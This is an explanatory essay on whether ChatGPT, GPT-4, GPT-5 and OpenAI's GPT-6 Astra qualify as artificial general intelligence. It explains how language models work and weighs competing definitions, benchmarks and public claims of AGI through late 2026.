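# Whether ChatGPT and Similar Language Models Are General Intelligence, and Whether Chains of Them Could Be

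## Language models and the claim that they are generally intelligent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are also LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The term has no agreed definition, and the same model can qualify as AGI under one definition in use but not under another.

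Since 2023, some researchers and executives have said that LLMs are already AGI, or an early form of it, and others have replied that the models fail at any task that requires real generality. A second dispute is whether a system that links many uses of a model with memory and tools could have a generality that the model lacks on its own, or would be a series of narrow components. Both disputes depend on what a model does when someone uses it.

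### How a language model produces text

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, often words or parts of words. Given the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, called weights. After "The capital of France is" it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply or the text reaches a length limit. A chatbot writes everything this way, including computer programs and proofs.

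The weights come from training, which has several stages. In pre-training the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If the model gave probability 0.9 to the token that actually came next, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If it gave probability 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. So training pushes the model to give real continuations high probability.

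Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that next-word prediction is a special task, even though it looks as narrow as chess. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, his reason is that predicting well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, being able to add helps a model predict what follows the equals sign across millions of different sums. But you can't tell from a low loss whether a model has learned to add or has learned a patchwork of shortcuts that work on sums like the ones in its training text. Much of the argument about generality is about which of these happened.

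After pre-training, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests and good replies written by people. Usually, raters then compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusts the first model's weights to favor replies with a high predicted rating. The first ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which was trained this way.

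Reinforcement learning for reasoning came later and became well known with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. In this training, the model works on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. It writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, so nobody has to write reasoning for the model to copy. Each token of reasoning becomes input for the next, which lets the model use more computation on hard problems and correct mistakes along the way.

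OpenAI released its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The company has not published the model's architecture, but its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits heavy investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as its users intend), so the general training method is still the one described above.

### What one call retains

A call is one request to a model. The model receives text and generates a reply, and then the call ends. During a call, the model has two sources of information: its weights, which hold whatever training left there, and its context window, which is the text it can take into account during that call. Astra's context window holds about 1.05 million tokens, and a single reply can run to 128,000, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. The window has room for several long novels. Astra's training knowledge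 stops at 30 April 2026, so anything more recent has to be included in the context window.

Ordinary use does not change a language model's weights. Suppose someone invents a card game, explains the rules to a model and spends an hour correcting its play. The play may well improve, because the rules and corrections are in the context window. But a new call starts from the same weights as before the lesson and contains nothing about the game unless somebody supplies the text again. Even within a single conversation, each new message triggers a new call, and the conversation seems continuous because software sends the earlier transcript along with the message.

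ChatGPT is the product built around the model. It includes that transcript-keeping software, standing instructions from OpenAI that the user doesn't see, web search, a place to run code and, by now, control of a browser or a whole computer. At launch it had no memory between conversations, but today it can save notes and put them back into the context window later. The model inside has also changed many times. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out on the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was released to the public in March 2023.

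"ChatGPT can do this" may therefore be a statement about a set of weights, the software around them, or both. The software alone can make a large difference to the result. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small, unfamiliar games without giving them instructions. With the same weights, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, which discards the model's reasoning after each move, and 99.9% under a set-up that lets it keep that reasoning, as Business Standard reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

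### Who has claimed what

OpenAI called the first ChatGPT a low-key research preview and did not present it as AGI. Brockman told Stratechery that the company had been paying about 200 people to test it. The claims of AGI began with GPT-4. In March 2023, the month of its release, researchers at Microsoft reported in a paper that they had found "sparks" of AGI in the model, and described it as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and the AI researcher Peter Norvig went further and declared in an essay that AGI had arrived. According to Musser, their reason was that the LLMs of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They were claiming that the models could do a wide range of things, not that they did everything well. Agüera y Arcas contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first LLMs, which he calls general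 but barely articulate.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it, sued the company in a California court at the end of February 2024. His complaint alleged, among other things, that GPT-4 was already AGI. According to Musk, OpenAI's licence to Microsoft excluded AGI, so Microsoft would have had no right to the model. He withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the court had ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, and filed a new one in federal court that August.

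In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a commentary in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another. A month later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "We've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). That spring OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still placed AGI in the future, saying in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models are "going to go to AGI".

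By 3 September, when OpenAI launched Astra, Brockman had begun to speak of AGI in the present tense. Reporters at the briefing asked him whether the company had reached AGI, and he replied, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But he left it to readers to decide whether Astra counted for them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* also quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he had said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI.

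Huang dropped the qualifications when he congratulated OpenAI on Astra, writing "AGI has arrived" on the social network X on Sunday 6 September. As The Next Web points out in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Because of these ties, his statement adds little to whatever the tests show, though they don't make him wrong.

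Neither man named a test that Astra had passed and that would settle whether it was AGI. The AGI Society, which soon compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the years, wrote in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web took Brockman to be using OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", but his quoted remarks don't adopt that phrase as a standard. It would not help much if they did, because the phrase leaves open the questions that Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age: which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory? The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra's result was meaningful progress but that the foundation was not claiming the model was AGI.

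Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he said it was "sort of" here, or close. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term long before the companies did, told Musser that Astra could only do faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His complaint is more about the level of Astra's work than its range, so someone who accepts Agüera y Arcas's idea of generality could agree with him and still call Astra AGI.

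By late November the stronger claims had moved on to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in virtually every field. The Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had prompted them on 20 November by announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, though El Cronista noted that he didn't identify the model or offer specific evidence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote a little more cautiously the same day that "superintelligence is arriving," as Anews reported in *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

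The proof looks better supported than the slogans about it. According to Inc. Russia, it ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning step by step, and by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks in which all the main tests succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it as solved. Even a fully accepted proof would show extraordinary ability in only one field, achieved by a mathematician and a model together, and would not by itself show that the model is generally intelligent.

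Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed to that gap in a reply to Musk. He said that cars that drive themselves in all conditions still don't exist, although driving is something "most 17 year olds can learn in 20 hours of practice". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* also reports a reader's reply that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. How much the example counts against an LLM depends partly on whether AGI has to include physical skills. The rough definition above, which refers to "cognitive tasks", leaves that open.

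Some of the people closest to the technology still put AGI in the future. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after the November results, which implies he thinks it hasn't arrived. Altman, speaking at an Amazon conference on 1 December, promised that OpenAI's next class of models would be more intelligent than anything else people have ever encountered. *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (ETV Bharat, 2026) does not report him claiming that AGI was already here.

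### The model and the system

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were talking about models and what next-word prediction had put into their weights, while Brockman was talking about a wider system that can include written notes. When the Stratechery interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning after training, he answered that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes is a detail. He cares about having "a system that operates the way you would expect for a real AI". He added that notes and fairly short contexts had turned out to go "unreasonably far".

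In a chain of calls to a language model, the output of one call, such as a note, becomes part of the input to another. One question is whether a model is generally intelligent, given its weights and what it can do within a call. A separate question is whether a system built from many calls, with memory and tools, could be. Evidence about one doesn't always apply to the other. A model may forget the rules of an invented card game, while a system that contains it keeps them by writing them down and looking them up next time. A chain may also succeed because a programmer worked out the steps in advance, in which case part of the intelligence it shows is the programmer's.

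People can also credit one model with another's work. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. As the AGI Society observed, Astra cannot necessarily do by itself what several systems have demonstrated together.

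## What counts as artificial general intelligence

A definition of AGI has to specify which tasks count, how well a system must do them and whom to compare it with. The main definitions differ on these points, so the same model can qualify under one and fail under another. Three easy cases help to check a definition. It should deny general intelligence to a pocket calculator, which beats everyone at arithmetic but does nothing else, and to a chess engine, and it should grant it to a person who thinks normally but cannot move. Most definitions easily exclude the two machines, but several have trouble including the person.

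### Success across all environments

The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far.

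In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, while guesses of zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this format.

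The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because an infinite number of environments cannot be averaged equally.

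A chess engine earns reward in chess and almost nowhere else, so its score, like the calculator's, is close to zero. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. The person who cannot move does well as long as the test offers her an action she can take, such as looking at one side of a screen. The formula requires only some form of output, and Legg and Hutter accept that the intelligence of an agent that never acted would be unobservable.

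*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two technical problems with the measure. The length of the shortest program depends on which reference machine runs it, so a different choice of machine can change the scores. An agent's score also depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. In addition, no general procedure can compute $K$, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula as a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. The workaround in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) is to run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results.

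Legg and Hutter's definition would rank ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Astra if anyone could compute their scores, but it sets no threshold for AGI, so it doesn't determine whether any of them qualifies. It lets an agent's action depend on the whole history, and an LLM's history is whatever its context window holds. A model that picks up a new game from the transcript has therefore learned it in their sense, even though its weights stay fixed. Once the transcript is too long for the window, the model on its own loses part of the history.

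### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI more practically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard points out that this definition requires both capability across many kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without someone directing each action.

The charter's wording leaves a lot open. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare it with Google's phrase about AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and Microsoft's about matching people at all tasks. They note that the human in each definition could be the best person at the task, a random person or an average one. Taken literally, "economically valuable work" also includes nursing, roofing and cooking. A model without a body can't do a large part of the economy's work, however well it reasons, so people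 who apply the charter to LLMs usually have computer work in mind.

The calculator and the chess engine fail the charter's test, but so does everyone, including the person who can't move, because nobody outperforms other people at most kinds of work. The test may still be useful if OpenAI wanted to mark the point at which AI could replace most labor. But a system could fall well short of it and still be as generally intelligent as any human being.

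The first ChatGPT answered messages and could not carry out a job on its own, so it met neither half of the definition. GPT-4 was a better version of the same thing. By the time GPT-5 came out in 2025, researchers had started to test models on the kind of work people are paid to do. For OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations created tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compare a model's finished product with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

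Models released around the same time probably got such different results because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs. Each GDPval task comes with organized instructions and materials and requires one deliverable, while a freelance project can take days and involve many files that have to fit together. Both results are about a year old, so they can't establish what the newest models can do.

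OpenAI reports Astra's scores on several tests of office and computer work. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. The AutomationBench score seems inconsistent with "highly autonomous". None of these tests weights tasks by their share of the economy, so none measures "most economically valuable work". Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* also reports OpenAI's caution that it ran its evaluations in research settings or through its programming interface, where the instructions and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT. On the published evidence,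 Astra hasn't met the charter's definition, though it is much closer than GPT-4 was.

Other economic definitions make the threshold easier to check but lose the connection to intelligence. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes an Economic Turing Test, which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without realizing what it is. He considers AI transformative once it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Fletcher and Khan also describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profits can be checked in a company's accounts, but an ordinary product such as the iPhone, which has earned billions of dollars, can be just as profitable without being generally intelligent.

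### Breadth and level as separate scales

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed classifying systems by level instead of asking for a single yes or no. Their paper *Levels of AGI* places systems on a grid by breadth and performance, and measures performance by the share of skilled adults a system outperforms. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces much of the grid, and *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarizes the thresholds.

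| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
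| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues' framework classifies the machines well. It lists calculator software below the first level, as a narrow tool that isn't AI, and puts chess engines at the top of the narrow column. An engine stays in that column however good it becomes at chess. The person who can't move still belongs in the general column, because the framework concentrates on cognitive tasks.

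Her level is harder to state. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so someone at the Competent level across most tasks would be about as good as a typical translator at translation, a typical programmer at programming and a typical lawyer at law, which hardly anyone is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the same label for an easier standard, the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The median human can't program or draft a contract at all, so a model may meet that standard in many fields where it would still perform worse than a mediocre professional.

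The grid lists ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. GPT-4, which already ran in the paid version of ChatGPT when the paper appeared, falls in the same row. For later models, people have had to apply the framework themselves. In June 2026 *From AGI to ASI* still described current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. Three months later the consultancy Forrester called Astra AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its analysts judged Astra on learning, collaboration and tool-building rather than against a range of skilled adults, and they conceded that its learning lasts only for one session and its collaboration is still unreliable.

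Morris and colleagues didn't fix a list of tasks, so anyone who applies the grid has to choose them. Fletcher and Khan regard deciding which tasks should count, and how to sample them fairly, as the framework's main unsolved problem. Astra would place far up the general column on a sample heavy in writing and coding, but might not on one with many tasks that take weeks.

### Ten abilities and the trouble with averages

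*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fix a list of the abilities AGI requires. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. The paper derives ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each one 10 points, so an AI must score 100 to count as AGI.

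| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out missing terms of a sequence | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
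| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into narrower ones, each worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know), and 1 each for planning and adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost 2 of the induction points and the point for adapting to feedback. The tests are task descriptions with examples, and a person grades the answers by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this over a fixed set of questions partly because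 companies sometimes train models on material very close to well-known tests.

By this definition, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only those two models, but the first ChatGPT would presumably have scored below GPT-4's 27, because it ran on a weaker, text-only model. The researchers thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year of their paper.

The total is a plain average, and it can hide a complete failure. Put each of GPT-5's abilities on a scale of 0 to 100:

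$$90,\ 100,\ 100,\ 70,\ 40,\ 0,\ 40,\ 40,\ 60,\ 30.$$

GPT-5's ten scores add up to 570, so the average is 57. The zero for long-term memory storage lowers that average by only ten points compared with a perfect score of 100, as if excellent mathematics could make up for an inability to store new memories. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

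Fares Fourati takes the zero more seriously. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) he uses a family of means that includes both of these,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and lower values of $p$ let weak abilities drag the result down further. Fourati's measure is the average of $M_p$ over all $p$ from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. His argument is that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part.

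Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but the true value is 0. The 16% arises because he replaces each zero score with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, and a number a thousand times smaller would cut the result roughly in half. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 1 out of 100, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 39, while its average would barely change. Fourati supports his own measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% on that measure is closer than its average to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. But the two percentages are on unrelated scales, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

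People with disabilities make a harder problem for the stricter measure. A deaf person who doesn't speak and scores zero for auditory processing has a geometric mean of zero, even with full marks for everything else. Her score on Fourati's measure, with zero treated as exactly zero, is about 36%. Yet she is obviously a general intelligence. The zero for memory seems more damaging than a zero for hearing because so much else depends on memory, but a formula that treats the ten abilities alike can't account for how they work together. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total, which seems a better remedy than the stricter measure.

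The person who can't move does better, because the definition deliberately leaves out motor skills to focus on the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". She would still lose a few points on the speed tests, which include reaction times and moving a pointer, unless the examiner adapted them. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that test takers can look unintelligent merely because the procedure is unfamiliar or they have trouble perceiving the material. The calculator might get a point or two for arithmetic, and the chess engine would get almost nothing.

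An average score can also hide which tasks a system fails, even when no ability is at zero. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compare two systems with the same mean score, one of which fails only the hardest tasks while the other fails trivial ones. They propose arranging tasks by difficulty and measuring how widely a system's successes spread along that scale. By their measure, a system that succeeds at the easy tasks and fails everything above a certain difficulty is highly general, even if that difficulty is low. This fits Agüera y Arcas's description of the first LLMs as general but barely articulate.

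Astra's score on the ten abilities would depend largely on whether saved notes count as memory. ChatGPT's notes let it recall an address from earlier in the day, which is one of the memory tasks. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document search as "capability contortions", workarounds that make a system look more general than it is. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. If only that kind of memory counts, a model with fixed weights gets zero for storage and can't be AGI. If passing the tasks is enough, a model with good software around it might qualify. Their definition is about performance, which suggests that passing is enough, though their commentary suggests it isn't.

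Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, published a similar scheme in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it also has ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning and social cognition, and the researchers propose testing AI systems on all of them. Both schemes start from the psychology of human intelligence, but their lists only partly overlap, so a score of 57 on one wouldn't carry over to the other.

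### The general factor in test scores

Psychologists already used "general intelligence" to mean a single factor behind performance on many mental tests, not the number of things someone can do. Charles Spearman proposed this factor, $g$, in 1904 after noticing that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. To measure it, statisticians use the correlations among a set of tests to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. This combination, the first principal component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human scores. Researchers still dispute whether it reflects one real capacity or merely summarizes many overlapping ones.

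David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute asked whether language models show the same pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he treated models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests, and collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. For the 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. By Spearman's criterion, language models therefore have a stronger general factor than people do. On a scale where the weakest of the 19 is 0 and the strongest is 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a relative of the first ChatGPT's model, scored 14 on that component and GPT-4 scored 58.

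Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 on, when reasoning models such as o1 arrived. He interprets the drop as growing specialization but calls his results provisional. The later figure rests on just four models, and when he added models one by one to a single set, the component accounted for more than 90% of the variation throughout. In the later period, models were also scoring close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation for any factor to account for.

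His second argument for specialization is that after he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, with a mean of −0.24. This average is not evidence of specialization. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which alone forces a mean correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more interesting. Hard mathematics goes with hard science questions, and simple arithmetic problems go with coding.

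A strong factor may also appear simply because each company trains its newer models on more data with more computing power, so they improve at everything together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. He cites a larger study of 591 models, in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a share of 66% and argued that the pattern looks more like general achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge and practiced skill, than like general intelligence.

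The main limitation is that $g$ describes a population of test takers and is of little use for assessing any one of them. A chess engine or a calculator has no scores on other tests to correlate. The person who can't move can be placed on the human scale if the tests suit her, but the factor would remain even if she scored badly on all of them. A group of uniformly weak models could show a perfect general factor. So a high figure can't show that GPT-5 or Astra is AGI, nor can a falling one show that models are moving away from it.

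### Astra against the proposed tests

Instead of defining general intelligence, some researchers have proposed a task that only a general intelligence could do. The best known is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The second best known may be the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* A person who can't move would fail this test despite having general intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, says that AI systems might not qualify as AGI "because they cannot fold clothes or drive cars", and the same objection applies to that standard. The paper uses the example to show that AGI is a poor guide for policy, and advises governments to watch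 for specific dangerous abilities instead.

A week after the launch of Astra, the AGI Society compared the model's results with a long list of proposed criteria for AGI. The list includes the imitation game, the coffee test, Levels of AGI, and tests of whether a machine could hold ordinary jobs or create something its designers can't explain. It also includes ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage and the ARC tests, which follow François Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. The benchmark evidence is direct, and much of it is strong. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Other results are less impressive, such as 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. For the imitation game and the creativity test, the society could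 cite only results from earlier GPT models.

According to Diario TI, the society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI and concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra has reached it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that a single test will ever exist, and told Information Age that the word "general" probably rules one out. Nobody has yet tried Astra on several of the proposed tests, so those gaps in the comparison don't count against it as failures would.

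## What it means to call a model an early or partial general intelligence

Some people who won't call a language model AGI call it a proto-AGI, meaning an early, weak or partial form of general intelligence. These are different claims, and the same test result can support one and count against another.

Calling a model a "weak" general intelligence suggests that it can attempt every kind of cognitive task but does many of them badly, as in the "emerging" row of the Levels of AGI grid. Some success at every kind of task, including kinds nobody trained the model for, would support this claim. Failure on even the easiest examples of any one kind would refute it. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories may be such a failure, at least for the model without its surrounding software.

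"Partial" suggests that the model has reached human level in some abilities and lacks others. GPT-5 fits this description well, since it got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory. A critic could refute the claim by showing that the high scores came from something else, such as recall of published answers. The bigger problem is that the claim is too easy to satisfy. A pocket calculator is far above human level in one ability, so anyone who makes the claim has to say which abilities matter and how many a model needs.

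To call a model an "early" AGI is to predict that AGI will develop out of it or its successors, which no test of today's model can confirm. The prediction gains support if models of the same kind, improved by similar training, acquire the abilities they lacked. It fails if some essential ability stays missing however much the others improve, or if AGI comes from an unrelated design. Another view is that LLMs prepare the ground for AGI without being an early form of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, took roughly this view in December 2025, as reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

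### GPT-4 and its "sparks"

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI, a description that combines the partial and precursor claims. The team had access to the model while OpenAI was still developing it.

In a 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck said the usual benchmarks seemed useless to him because most were too easy for GPT-4 and their questions might have been in its training data. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench test to show whether a model had been trained on the test, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. So Bubeck's team relied heavily on creative, difficult questions whose answers they didn't expect to exist online.

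Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to produce diagrams from code. The result was abstract but recognizable, with a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online, and said that further experiments confirmed this. He concluded that the model had a concept of a unicorn and its parts. He may be right, but GPT-4 could also have adapted code for a horse or some other animal, which would take some flexibility, though less than Bubeck had in mind. A drawing like this also has no score, so it can't be used to measure how much later models have improved.

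GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. It scored higher on the Amazon questions than every human user of the practice website. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it, because the interview doesn't test abilities that any human candidate has, such as remembering today's work tomorrow.

He was just as open about a puzzle that GPT-4 couldn't solve. Suppose the task is to change one digit in $3 \times 7 + 21 \times 27 = 588$ so that the result becomes 609. A person can try each digit in turn and find that changing the last 7 on the left to an 8 works. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 instead picked a digit more or less at random. Its wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, and it made further mistakes trying to justify that answer. Reasoning models have probably overcome this limit, since Astra's score on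 FrontierMath would be hard to explain if it still couldn't try alternatives.

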